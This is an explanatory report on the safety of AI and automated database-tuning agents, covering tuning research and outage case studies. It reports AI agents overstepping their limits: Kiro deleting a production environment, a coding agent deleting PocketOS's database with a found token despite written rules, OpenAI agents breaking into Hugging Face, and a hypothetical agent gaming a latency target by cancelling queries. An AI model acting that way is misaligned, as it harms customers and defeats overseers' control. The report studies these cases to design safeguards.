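There is much less evidence for AgenticDB's safeguards than for its speed. The evidence for the safeguards consists of three example cases, with no count of how many bad proposals the checks caught or missed.

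In one case, the language model proposed loosening MySQL's transaction isolation level, the setting that controls how much simultaneous transactions can see of each other's changes. Loosening it can change a program's results as well as its speed. The validator rejected the proposal in less than a hundredth of a second, which saved about 90 seconds of applying, testing and undoing the change. In another case, the validator rejected the model's proposal to use an operating-system setting that the server did not support.

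The remaining case reached the database. The model set PostgreSQL's `wal_level` to "minimal" but left on the processes that send the database's log to other machines. PostgreSQL cannot start with that combination, so the restart failed. The recovery component found the conflict in the error log, restored the previous value, and brought the database back.

Yang and colleagues rightly present this as a success for recovery. But the validator is supposed to catch known conflicts, and it missed this one, which they describe in their introduction, citing the PostgreSQL manual. On a live system without a standby copy, the shop would have been down until the recovery finished.

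### Settings that depend on each other

A validator can only catch conflicts that someone has written down. Lin and colleagues built PerfEvolve, a tool that finds dependencies between settings by measurement. They varied 116 PostgreSQL settings one at a time, in about 6,300 runs on 150 virtual machines. Only 15 settings changed throughput by more than 5% of its default level. They then tested the influential settings in pairs and grouped the ones that depended on each other, so that an agent could tune each group together. The whole process took about 11,000 runs, and an agent that uses the results needs another 30 to 120 runs on each new system.

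An agent that tunes settings separately can miss how they interact. In PostgreSQL, `shared_buffers` sets the size of the database's cache, and `checkpoint_completion_target` controls how gradually the database writes changed data from that cache to disk. Lin and colleagues found the best value of each with the other at its default. Combining those values reduced throughput on a read-heavy order-processing benchmark by 13.4%, while searching both settings together raised it by 35.2%. They explain that a large cache combined with infrequent writing lets changed data accumulate and then overload the disk, although neither value causes trouble alone.

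The better configuration reduced performance on other workloads, by 4.3% on a write-heavy version of the benchmark and by up to 18.6% on a set of analytical queries. If a shop takes orders by day and runs sales reports at night on the same database, an agent that tunes the database at noon could slow down the reports.

Strong dependencies appeared to be common. Lin and colleagues tested 55 pairs made from 11 settings, and 33 pairs exceeded their threshold of 15%. For each pair they tried a low and a high value of both settings, which makes four combinations, and calculated:

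interaction = |HH − HL − LH + LL| ÷ average of the four

HH is the throughput with both settings high, HL with only the first high, LH with only the second high, and LL with both low. Suppose LL is 1,000 requests per second, and HL and LH are each 1,100. If the settings were independent, HH would be 1,200. If HH is 800 instead, the shortfall is 400 and the interaction is 40% of LL.

They ran each combination only once, however, so ordinary variation between runs can look like a dependency. Suppose two settings have no effect, so the true throughput is 1,000 in all four cases. If the runs give 1,050, 950, 950 and 1,050, each is off by only 5%, but the formula gives 20%, above the threshold. Lin and colleagues found that this quick test overstates interactions by a factor of about two. They used it to choose pairs for a finer test, with 16 combinations and three runs of each. After that test,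 the largest group contained only three or four settings. Dependencies are therefore common enough to matter, but an agent can still handle them a few at a time.

In Lin and colleagues' tables, the 35.2% figure is a gain over PostgreSQL's default settings, but they also give it as PerfEvolve's maximum advantage over earlier tuners. It appears twice, for the pair of settings above and for E2ETune with PerfEvolve's help, on analytical queries on a large server. E2ETune gained 33.6% there without help, so PerfEvolve added 1.6 percentage points.

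PerfEvolve was more useful for avoiding bad trials. When GPTuner used PerfEvolve's measured safe ranges on the small machines, every trial produced a working configuration, compared with 68–81% without them. On the large server, GPTuner's own configurations cut performance by more than half. Adding PerfEvolve's data made the results far better, but they were still 3.3% and 10.6% below the default on two of the three workloads. The ranges had been measured on a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, so they were only a rough guide for a server with a terabyte.

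### Checking the defaults against the manual

Lin and colleagues argue that agents should measure because documentation is out of date. Their measurements support this, but three of their statements about PostgreSQL don't quite match its manual.

They report that 0.5, which they call the default for `checkpoint_completion_target`, outperformed the recommended 0.9 by 15% on a read-heavy workload. But they tested version 16, for which PostgreSQL's *WAL Configuration* lists 0.9 as the default. The default was 0.5 until version 14, according to *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a guide to PostgreSQL's settings. The measured difference may still be real, but an agent that "restored the default" of 0.5 would be making a change that the manual advises against, because the lower value concentrates disk writes into bursts.

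Lin and colleagues are partly right about `random_page_cost`. This setting is the planner's estimate of how much longer it takes to read scattered data than consecutive data, and its default is 4.0. They attribute that value to the era of spinning hard disks. An earlier version of the PostgreSQL manual explains more fully that scattered reads are 40 times slower, but 90% of them find their data in memory, so the default is a tenth of 40. The same passage suggests about 1.1 for solid-state drives, so the guidance that Lin and colleagues found missing once existed.

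Mullane (2024), in *Changing the default random_page_cost value*, a proposal to PostgreSQL's developers, noted that the default hadn't changed since 2006 and argued for lowering it. But a lower value isn't always better. Lin and colleagues found that setting it to 1.0 made a write-heavy workload 1.4 times as fast and a read-heavy one 24% slower.

The planner estimates also weaken the case for some of the strong interactions. Six of the ten strongest pairs include one of these estimates, and the manual warns that changing them on the basis of "just a few experiments is very risky".

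The last mismatch concerns memory. Lin and colleagues list the link between `work_mem` and the number of connections as undocumented, though PostgreSQL's *Resource Consumption* warns that many sessions may sort at once and that total memory use could be many times the value of `work_mem`. It gives no formula that an agent or an engineer could check before making a change.

### The memory arithmetic

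Such a formula is easy to write for the simplest case, in which every connection runs one large sort:

memory needed = `shared_buffers` + connections × `work_mem`

The shop's server has 8 gigabytes of memory, with `shared_buffers` set to 2 gigabytes. A gigabyte in PostgreSQL is 1,024 megabytes, so 200 sorts of 64 megabytes each come to 12.5 gigabytes. The earlier figure of 12.8 assumed 1,000 megabytes per gigabyte.

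| Connections | `work_mem` | Memory for sorts | Total with shared buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 MB | 0.1 GB | 2.1 GB |
| 200 | 4 MB | 0.8 GB | 2.8 GB |
| 20 | 64 MB | 1.3 GB | 3.3 GB |
| 200 | 64 MB | 12.5 GB | 14.5 GB |

A database server with 8 gigabytes of memory can safely allow 200 connections if `work_mem` is 4 megabytes, or set `work_mem` to 64 megabytes if it allows only 20 connections. Combining 200 connections with a `work_mem` of 64 megabytes would need 14.5 gigabytes. An agent that tests each change separately would approve both and could crash the server.

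The formula is only a rough guide. Actual memory use will usually be lower, because many queries sort little or nothing, but it can be higher, because one complex query may run several sorts at once. PostgreSQL also uses hash tables to join and group data, and by default each table may use up to twice `work_mem`. *Beyond work_mem Myths*, a talk at PostgreSQL Conference Germany in April 2026, described `work_mem` as a soft limit that queries can far exceed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, notes that each connection needs memory for other purposes too.

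This affects the limit the shop's owners considered earlier, which would let the agent raise `work_mem` to 16 megabytes without approval. With 200 sorts, total memory use is about 5.1 gigabytes, which fits, but 200 hash tables of 32 megabytes each bring it to 8.25 gigabytes, which is too much. A safe limit therefore has to account for the kinds of query the shop runs, and someone has to revisit it whenever the number of connections changes.

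### What benchmark gains leave out

A benchmark might not have revealed this crash. Lin and colleagues ran their order-processing tests with 16 simultaneous clients and their analytical queries one at a time. At 64 megabytes per sort, 16 clients need 1 gigabyte, so the setting would have looked safe and probably fast.

Short tests can also miss delayed effects. By default, PostgreSQL writes all changed data to disk every five minutes, or sooner if its log grows large. Most of AgenticDB's benchmark runs lasted 60 seconds, so a run that changed little data could end before one of these writes happened.

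How much an agent improves performance also depends on the settings it starts from. Lin and colleagues measured their gains against PostgreSQL's default configuration, in which `shared_buffers` is typically 128 megabytes. For a dedicated server, the PostgreSQL manual suggests starting at 25% of memory, which is 2 gigabytes on an 8-gigabyte machine. An engineer has probably tuned any busy production database at least once, which leaves less for an agent to gain.

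Load on a production system also shifts by the hour and the season. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can focus on the wrong settings if the workload moves away from the one they profiled. They recommend monitoring the workload and repeating the measurements. Each repeat requires more trials, and the load may have changed again by the time the agent finishes.

In these tests, the database had a machine to itself, but production machines often run several programs. For analytical queries on MySQL, AgenticDB set the main cache to 40 of the server's 64 gigabytes of memory. If another program on that server needed 30 gigabytes, the two would exceed the server's memory, and the other program might fail even though the agent had not changed it.

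Finally, the search itself can disrupt service, which benchmarks don't measure. A change to `shared_buffers` takes effect only when the database restarts, which disconnects every user and empties the cache. If GPTuner ran its 100 trials on a live database for a minute each, at the failure rates that Lin and colleagues measured, customers would face 19 to 32 minutes of crashes or severe slowdowns. A service that promises 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes a month. Safe exploration methods try to avoid the worst trials. A team can also search on a copy of the database, but the quality of the result then depends on how closely the copy's workload matches that of real customers.

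## What goes wrong when automated changes run without review?

GPTuner crashed a database in Lin and colleagues' tests, but the crash didn't affect any customers. Failures on live systems are harder to study because companies publish few full accounts of them. The best-documented cases involve coding agents and ordinary automation rather than tuning agents, but a tuning agent with write access could do damage in the same ways.

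### Kiro and Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two mainland China regions. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Kiro is designed to build software rather than tune it, but in this case it reportedly had a problem to solve and enough access to change a production system, as a tuning agent would.

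The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter who, according to GeekWire, said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" on which the service ran. This can be a sensible way to repair a test system, since a fresh copy carries over none of the old faults, but on a live system customers have no service until the new copy is ready.

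In *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, Landymore reports that the employees also said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions. Nobody had asked a second person to approve the changes, although AWS engineers normally would. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, adds that three employees linked an earlier outage to Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding assistant.

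Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had contacted the company about it, and that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

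The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. An overly broad role explains why the agent was able to delete it, but not why it did. Amazon also told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. If so, someone had either turned that request off or approved the deletion, and Amazon's explanation doesn't establish which. The employees' statement that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests that the request had been turned off.

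Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the employees are anonymous, Amazon sells agents like Kiro, and its reply was only 252 words long. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test that claim, a reader would need to know how many changes engineers and agents each made, and how many of each went wrong.

Amazon has since required peer review for production access, though The Stack noted that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents.

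A similar disagreement followed a series of outages in Amazon's retail business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" and a "high blast radius" among the features of recent incidents. Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that it was caused by a user error that Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far. This is weak evidence about AI, but both the note and the reply describe errors that spread too far.

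### DynamoDB's empty address record

AWS published a much fuller account of the outage that began on the night of 19 October 2025. The fault was in conventional, non-AI automation that maintained the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

A program that uses DynamoDB first looks up its address in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. Services like DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which need to change whenever AWS adds capacity or hardware fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that keep these records current. The DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan for which load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming requests, should receive traffic. The DNS Enactor applies each plan. Three copies of the Enactor run independently so that the work continues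 if one fails. Before applying a plan, a copy checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

The plan numbers in this example are invented to make the sequence easier to follow. Enactor A picks up plan 100, confirms that it is newer than plan 99, and begins updating the records one by one. A is unusually slow and has to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the Planner produces dozens of newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applies plan 140 to every record. B then starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 140. At that moment, A reaches DynamoDB's main record for the region and overwrites plan 140 with plan 100, because it never repeats its earlier check, which was correct when made. B's clean-up then deletes plan 100 as obsolete, although that plan is now in use, and every address in the record disappears.

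Engineers call this kind of bug a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. The bug also left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply a later plan, so the automation could not repair its own error.

The record went empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25, and customers could connect again by 2:40.

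Other services took much longer to recover. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, manages its physical servers through leases that it must keep renewing through DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, EC2's management system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14, after trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected management machines. By 5:28, EC2 had restored all the leases.

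A backlog then delayed the network settings for new virtual machines. An automatic health checker tested some of these machines before their settings arrived, so it took working equipment out of service. It put the equipment back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the checker, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more working capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned the failover off, which cleared the connection errors. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 p.m.

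AWS disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race condition. A person reviewing individual plans would probably not have caught this failure, since plans 100 and 140 were both valid when the Planner made them. The danger came from the delay between checking a plan and applying it. A tuning agent can make the same mistake. If the shop's agent sees 20 database connections on a quiet morning and decides that 64 megabytes of `work_mem` is safe, that decision is out of date by evening, when there are 200 connections.

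### Better figures, worse service

An agent can improve the figure it was told to improve while making the service worse. Suppose the shop's owners ask for a 99th percentile latency below 200 milliseconds. PostgreSQL has a setting, `statement_timeout`, that cancels any query still running after a chosen time, and the agent sets it to 150 milliseconds. Requests for long order histories now return an error page. If the dashboard measures latency only for successful requests, it shows latency falling below the target. But if 150 of every 10,000 requests used to be slow, those 150 now fail, mostly for the customers who have ordered the most.

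Automation can also fail because it monitors the wrong metric. GitHub, which hosts software code, had an outage of nearly eight hours on 17 August 2026. At its peak, about 20% of web requests and 50% of some downloads failed, according to ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements*. GitHub's automatic scaling policy should have added capacity, but it did not. The newsletter Main Branch explains that the policy monitored a main service, while the part that had reached its limit was a sidecar, a helper program that runs beside the service.

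GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* attributes the outage to a lack of capacity and says that no code or configuration change caused it. Monthly commits, the code changes that developers save to GitHub, had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. This is consistent with a faulty policy, because a rule based on the wrong figure can cause no problems for months until traffic grows. An agent that relied on the same figure would also have concluded that the service had spare capacity, and might have reduced that capacity to save money.

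### Harm after the measurements end

Some changes help at first and do damage later. When a program updates a row, PostgreSQL keeps the old version until a background process called autovacuum frees the space for reuse. Suppose the shop's agent slows autovacuum down. The disk has less work to do, latency improves by 5% in an hour-long test, and the agent keeps the change. If the orders table takes up 20 gigabytes and now accumulates 2 gigabytes of old rows a day, it doubles in size in ten days, and a query that reads the whole table takes about twice as long. By then the agent may have made a dozen other changes, and an engineer has to work out which change caused the slowdown.

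The same problem affects checks after a repair. An agent that had restored DynamoDB's record and tested it at 2:40 a.m. would have found it correct, although the disruption for EC2 customers continued for more than 11 hours after that. A longer test helps only if it also covers the systems that depend on the changed one.

### Controllers that undo each other's work

Two automated systems can each work well alone and still interfere with each other. Suppose an online shop has ten web servers at 45% CPU use. One program cuts costs by removing servers whenever average use is below 50%, and it removes two. The remaining eight run at about 56%, pages slow down, and a second program, which keeps latency low, adds two servers. Use falls back to 45%, and the first program removes two servers again.

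Each round makes the service a little worse than if the number of servers had stayed at ten, because new servers start with empty caches. Testing either program alone would not reveal the problem, and an engineer reading a log of their decisions would miss it if they checked only whether each decision followed its program's rule.

Programs can conflict even when they have the same goal. DynamoDB's Enactors were copies of one program with the same task, and one still overwrote the other's work. A company that runs several tuning agents, or one agent alongside older scaling rules, has to decide which of them controls each setting. It also has to account for engineers, because an agent may undo a manual correction within minutes.

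### One error in many places

An engineer who changes 300 databases by hand, at five minutes each, needs 25 hours and will probably notice if the first few crash. An agent can change all 300 within a minute. If its reasoning is wrong for one database, it may well be wrong for all of them, because they run the same software and the agent applies the same logic to each. A canary test, which tries the change on a few databases first, limits this risk only if the agent cannot skip it.

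Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, had a failure of this kind on 20 February 2026. Some of its customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. Staff used to remove a block by hand when a customer wanted to stop using it. The company replaced this step with a scheduled clean-up task as part of a programme to make changes safer (Cloudflare, 2026).

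An automated Cloudflare task was supposed to request only the address blocks awaiting deletion, but its request contained a bug. The server returned every block, and the task began withdrawing addresses that customers were still using, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026). Those customers' websites and applications became unreachable. Cyber Security News reports that the outage lasted six hours and seven minutes and affected 25% of customer-owned blocks.

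Cloudflare wanted to replace the manual process because it was slow and had risks of its own. But an employee handling one customer's request could normally harm only that customer, while the bug in the scheduled task could harm more than one.

### Permissions wider than the task

Suppose the shop's owners want the agent to adjust `work_mem` and, to save time, give it the database administrator's password. That password also lets the agent delete the orders table. Nothing goes wrong for months, and then the agent runs into an error and tries to clear it with a command that nobody had imagined it would use.

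In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, according to founder Jeremy Crane's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Crane said it responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the database and its latest backups. The most recent backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old.

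The agent found an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, stored elsewhere in the system. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that nothing restricted what the token could do and that Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

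Most public details come from Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers. Press reports emphasized the agent's "confession", a message listing the rules it had broken. But a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action without having followed that reasoning at the time, so the message is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. The unrestricted token matters more, because if it had worked only on the test copy, the same wrong decision would have destroyed nothing that customers needed.

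Agents seldom need such broad access to do useful work. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent used by the team that runs the servers behind Kiro. The agent investigates alarms, and the on-call engineer decides what to do. Of its tool calls, 96.9% only read data. After one alarm at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, it had a diagnosis and a recommended next step ready in under 14 minutes. This is a single example chosen by a team with a product to promote, but the share of read-only calls suggests that a team can restrict an agent's write access without losing much of the agent's help with diagnosis.

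### Agents that exceed their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later discussed the incident in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a response to the talk, reliability engineer Hochstein (2026) argues that the agents pursued their goals in ways a person would not have, rather than making a mistake. He writes that people would call it unreasonable if a colleague used previously unknown security flaws to get around company controls and finish a job. The main lesson he draws from the talk is that autonomous agents can behave in ways people would never have expected.

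The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of hacking ability, which gave the agents goals and tools that an agent adjusting memory limits would not normally have, so it does not show how often a tuning agent would exceed its authority. Still, the incident makes it harder to assume that instructions will keep a capable model within bounds. Choosing a stronger model may not help either. Hochstein argues that agents' behaviour will become harder to predict as models improve, though he has no measurements to support this.

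Telemetry that outsiders have influenced could also lead an agent beyond its authority, which is one more reason to treat it as untrusted input.

Hochstein's main concern is agents that respond to outages. Boris Tane, who has started a company to build such agents, proposes that software should handle alerts first and call a person only when it encounters something new. Hochstein thinks this will often work, but he expects that one day an agent will face a problem it does not understand, try to fix it anyway, and make it worse. The engineers who arrive later will have to distinguish the original fault from the effects of the agent's attempted repairs, possibly while the agent is still making changes. In August 2026 he still described this as a future incident.

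A tuning agent starts with a system that works and can usually return to the last good settings. It loses that advantage if it keeps trying new settings after a failed change, or if the change destroyed something that the old settings cannot bring back.

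## How can a bad change be prevented, contained or undone?

Restoring the old settings does not repair every kind of damage, so engineers set up several checks that run before a change takes effect. Each check catches some errors that the others miss.

### One change from proposal to confirmation

The web shop's agent has found that sorting long order histories spills data to disk, so it proposes raising `work_mem` from 4 to 64 megabytes. As before, the shop's figures are invented.

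First, ordinary code like AgenticDB's validator checks that the setting exists and that the value is in range, then calculates the memory needed. Assuming the maximum of 200 connections, it gets 14.5 gigabytes on a machine that has 8. The code rejects the proposal, and the agent proposes 12 megabytes instead, which is enough for most of the shop's sorts. Even if all 200 connections built hash tables of twice that size, the total would be 6.7 gigabytes. The code should repeat these checks just before the change takes effect, because DynamoDB's outage began with a check that was out of date by the time the program acted on it.

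The next safeguard is a dry run, in which the system reports what a command would do without doing it. Kubernetes offers this for many of its commands, and PostgreSQL can list the errors in an edited configuration file before loading it. A dry run can also show how much a command would affect. For example, it could have listed the address blocks that Cloudflare's clean-up task was about to withdraw, and a simple comparison would have shown that customers were still using many of them. But a dry run of a settings change doesn't show whether the database will be faster afterwards.

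Narrow permissions limit the damage if the agent does something that nobody checked. Since version 15, PostgreSQL has let an administrator grant the right to change one named setting across the server, so the shop's agent doesn't need the administrator's password. The grant doesn't limit the value, so to enforce a ceiling of 12 megabytes, the shop needs a small program that holds the credential instead of the agent and refuses anything higher. The agent must not be able to edit that program.

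The change then goes to a canary, one copy of the database that answers a twentieth of the order-history queries. This protects most customers, but it can hide the most important fault here, running out of memory. The canary handles about 10 large sorts at once instead of 200. At the rejected setting of 64 megabytes each, those sorts would use only 0.6 gigabytes, so the setting would have passed. A canary tests a memory limit properly only if that machine gets as much traffic as it would at the busiest hour.

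While the canary runs, a monitoring program checks whether it meets the service-level objective of completing 99% of requests within 200 milliseconds. The program should compare the canary with an unchanged copy over the same minutes, since both will slow down if the shop gets busy at noon. It should also count failed requests as slow ones, or an agent could improve the figure by cancelling queries.

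The comparison needs enough requests to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose 1.5% of requests are slow on the unchanged copy and 0.5% on the canary. After 100 requests on each, the expected counts are 1.5 and 0.5, and chance could easily reverse them. After 10,000, they are 150 and 50, which is a clear difference. If the canary receives one request a second, 10,000 requests take nearly three hours. A smaller canary harms fewer customers but takes longer to reveal a problem.

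A rate limit controls how fast the change spreads after that. An agent that can alter 300 databases in a minute might be allowed ten an hour, so a fault that appears within the first hour affects ten databases instead of 300. But the agent would still change all 300 in 30 hours, long before anyone would notice the slowed autovacuum in the earlier example, which took ten days to double the size of a table. A limit on how often any program may change the same setting also helps when two controllers keep undoing each other's changes.

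Finally, the shop needs to write a rollback rule before the trial, such as going back to 4 megabytes if more than 2% of requests miss the target over five minutes. A separate program should apply the rule, so that rollback does not depend on the agent detecting its own mistake. If nothing triggers the rule, the shop confirms the change only after the next busy Friday.

### Safe exploration on a live database

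An agent that searches for good settings on a live database may try hundreds of configurations, and each trial can slow the service for customers. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases*, ran two conventional tuners on a MySQL database. Between 50% and 70% of the configurations they tried were worse than the default. The database also hung twice because a tuner allotted more memory than the machine had. Searching on a copy would keep such problems away from customers, but when the researchers gradually changed the workload, the best configurations from the search became worse than the default after 75 minutes.

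Their alternative, OnlineTune, searches on the live database and tries a configuration only if it expects even a disappointing result to be acceptable:

μ(θ, c) − β × σ(θ, c) > τ

Here θ is the configuration and c is the current workload. The predicted performance is μ, and σ is the uncertainty of that prediction. The number β sets how cautious the tuner is, so β × σ is a safety margin. The floor, τ, is the lowest acceptable performance, normally what the database would achieve with its default settings under the same workload.

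Suppose the floor is 1,000 transactions a second. OnlineTune predicts 1,200 for configuration A, with a margin of 300. Throughput could be as low as 900, so OnlineTune rejects A. For configuration B, it predicts 1,080 with a margin of 60. The low end is 1,020, so OnlineTune allows B. The expected-improvement formula described earlier would rank A above B.

OnlineTune usually picks the allowed configuration with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the prediction plus the margin. Occasionally it picks one with a very uncertain prediction at the edge of the allowed group, to learn whether it can safely go further.

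The prediction and margin come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts similar performance for similar configurations. The margin is therefore small near configurations OnlineTune has already tried and grows with distance from them, so OnlineTune has to move in short steps. At first, it moves each setting no more than about 5% of that setting's range from the best known configuration. It doubles that limit after a run of improvements and halves it after a run of failures. It also keeps separate models for different kinds of workload, because settings that suit daytime orders may not suit evening reports.

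The assumption that similar settings perform similarly fails where performance drops suddenly. In the shop, `work_mem` values of 8, 16 and 24 megabytes might each be faster than the last, so a model would predict that 32 is faster still, with a small margin. But 200 sorts of 32 megabytes, plus the shared buffers, need 8.25 gigabytes, and the server runs out of memory. Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop in a MySQL setting that limits how many threads may run at once, where zero means no limit and one means a single thread. The model treated zero and one as neighbours, although switching between them can cripple the database.

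OnlineTune therefore also consults fixed rules, such as a ban on allotting more memory than the machine has. But if the model and a rule conflict several times, OnlineTune ignores the rule once and tries the configuration, and after enough safe trials it loosens the rule. This is reasonable for a rule of thumb about cache sizes but dangerous for a memory limit, because a few three-minute trials at a quiet hour would make the limit seem unnecessary. Operators can set a higher threshold for overriding rules they trust, but OnlineTune should never be able to override a memory limit.

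In tests on a cloud server, OnlineTune adjusted 40 settings that take effect without a restart, every three minutes for 400 rounds. It never crashed the database, while the conventional tuners crashed it several times. Between 22.2% and 97.8% of the conventional tuners' configurations fell below the floor, and OnlineTune reduced the number of these by 91.0% to 99.5%. A 1% slowdown and a near-standstill count equally in these figures. Over the whole run, OnlineTune also performed 16.2% to 21.9% better than settings chosen by experienced administrators, which are a harder standard to beat than MySQL's defaults.

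Caution slowed the search on one workload and sped it up on another. With an unchanging order-processing workload, OnlineTune needed 176 rounds to come within 10% of the best estimated result, compared with 74 for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. At three minutes a round, that is almost nine hours instead of under four. On a workload modelled on Twitter, OnlineTune needed 129 rounds and Bayesian optimisation needed 158, probably because OnlineTune wasted fewer trials on poor configurations.

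The rule can still fail. When the test workload switched from orders to analytical queries, OnlineTune applied several configurations that performed below the floor before it adapted. It did the same at the start of a test on a real workload, although none of those configurations was more than 10% worse than the default. OnlineTune reads the workload at the start of each three-minute round and then applies one configuration for the rest of it, so a sudden surge of customers can make a safe configuration unsafe before the round ends.

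Another problem is that the margin is reliable only if someone knows in advance a limit on how sharply performance can change from one configuration to the next. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers currently cannot derive such a limit from what they normally know about a system, and concludes that nobody can ensure in practice that methods relying on one are safe. Experiments in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) support this. When the margin was set with a common shortcut, the true values of random mathematical functions sometimes fell outside it. Using such margins, SafeOpt, the best-known method of this kind, made unsafe choices even under fairly easy conditions. Neither paper criticizes OnlineTune in particular, but OnlineTune calculates its margin from the same kind of model.

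The floor also protects only what it measures. A configuration that raises throughput by weakening crash protection would pass.

### Testing an index after building it

Microsoft has run automatic tuning with automatic rollback on customers' databases for years, so the service's record is better evidence about production than any experiment on test machines. It is part of Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's cloud database, and works mainly on indexes. An index lets the database find rows without reading the whole table, but it takes up space and slows writes because the database must update it whenever the data changes.

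Das, Grbic and colleagues (2019) report in *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* that the service had by then been generally available for more than two years. It made recommendations for every database in Azure SQL Database and applied them automatically in a large fraction of those databases. They credit it with making hundreds of thousands of databases significantly faster.

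The service proposes an index it expects to help, unless the index would push the database above 90% of its maximum size or the table is larger than 10 gigabytes. It waits until processor and disk use is low before building the index. Once the build has started, the service does not pause or cancel it, even if the database unexpectedly gets busy, so the safeguard depends on a good guess about the next quiet period.

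After building the index, the service compares each affected query's processor time with what it was before, as SQLPerformance's *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) explains. Microsoft says that this takes between 30 minutes and 72 hours, and longer for queries that run rarely. If a query slows down, the service removes the index immediately. It also removes an index that brings no significant improvement. In 2018, the service did not review an index's performance again once it had passed, so this test would not catch harm that began later.

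Azure had to revert around 11% of the indexes it created automatically because queries became slower, according to an earlier report cited by Wu, Dutt and colleagues in *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning*. Regressions were therefore not rare, although Microsoft's documentation calls them "unlikely" and the service is mature and proposes only changes that are predicted to help.

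Index tuners typically get this expectation by asking the database to estimate how a query would run if an index existed, without building it. The estimate depends on how many rows the database expects to find. If the shop's database expects 10 matching orders but there are 100,000, it may use a new index to look up each order separately, which takes far longer than reading the table once. Wu and colleagues at Microsoft found that underestimates of this kind caused most of the serious slowdowns in their data.

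They also tuned 724 queries one at a time, which cut their total running time from 5.44 to 2.88 hours but made 46 of them slower. When they instead added indexes one at a time, the total running time of one customer's workload rose from 8.7 to 13.3 hours, although only 20 of the 140 steps counted as regressions. A few bad indexes can outweigh many good ones, so the service has to check each query rather than rely on an average.

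Today the service does much less unless a customer asks for more. Microsoft set new defaults in March 2020, and they still apply:

| Action | What it does | Azure SQL Database default |
|---|---|---|
| Force last good plan | Returns a query to an earlier, faster way of running | On |
| Create index | Builds an index and tests its effect | Off |
| Drop index | Removes duplicate indexes and those unused for 90 days | Off |

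Microsoft's *New Azure SQL Database automatic tuning default settings* (2020) gives no reason for the choice except that the settings should provide optimal performance. The action that stays on is the easiest of the three to reverse, because it neither builds nor deletes anything. However, in SQL database in Fabric, a related Microsoft service, automatic index creation is on by default.

The safeguards also depend on how a change is applied. If someone runs the recommended SQL command directly, Microsoft provides neither the performance test nor the automatic reversal. An agent with its own database login could read Azure's recommendation, run the command itself, and create the same index without these safeguards.

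### Undoing a failed repair

Adding an index is a single change that can be undone by dropping the index. A repair may take a dozen commands, and the system may be worse halfway through than at the start. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for such repairs, called transactional no-regression. STRATUS is a group of language-model agents that repair failures in cloud systems, so this evidence is about mitigation rather than tuning.

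The rule needs a measure of how bad things are. Chen and colleagues define severity as:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violated service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. If alerts have a weight of 1, missed targets 5 and unhealthy machines 2, a failure with six alerts, one missed target and two unhealthy machines has a severity of 6 + 5 + 4 = 15.

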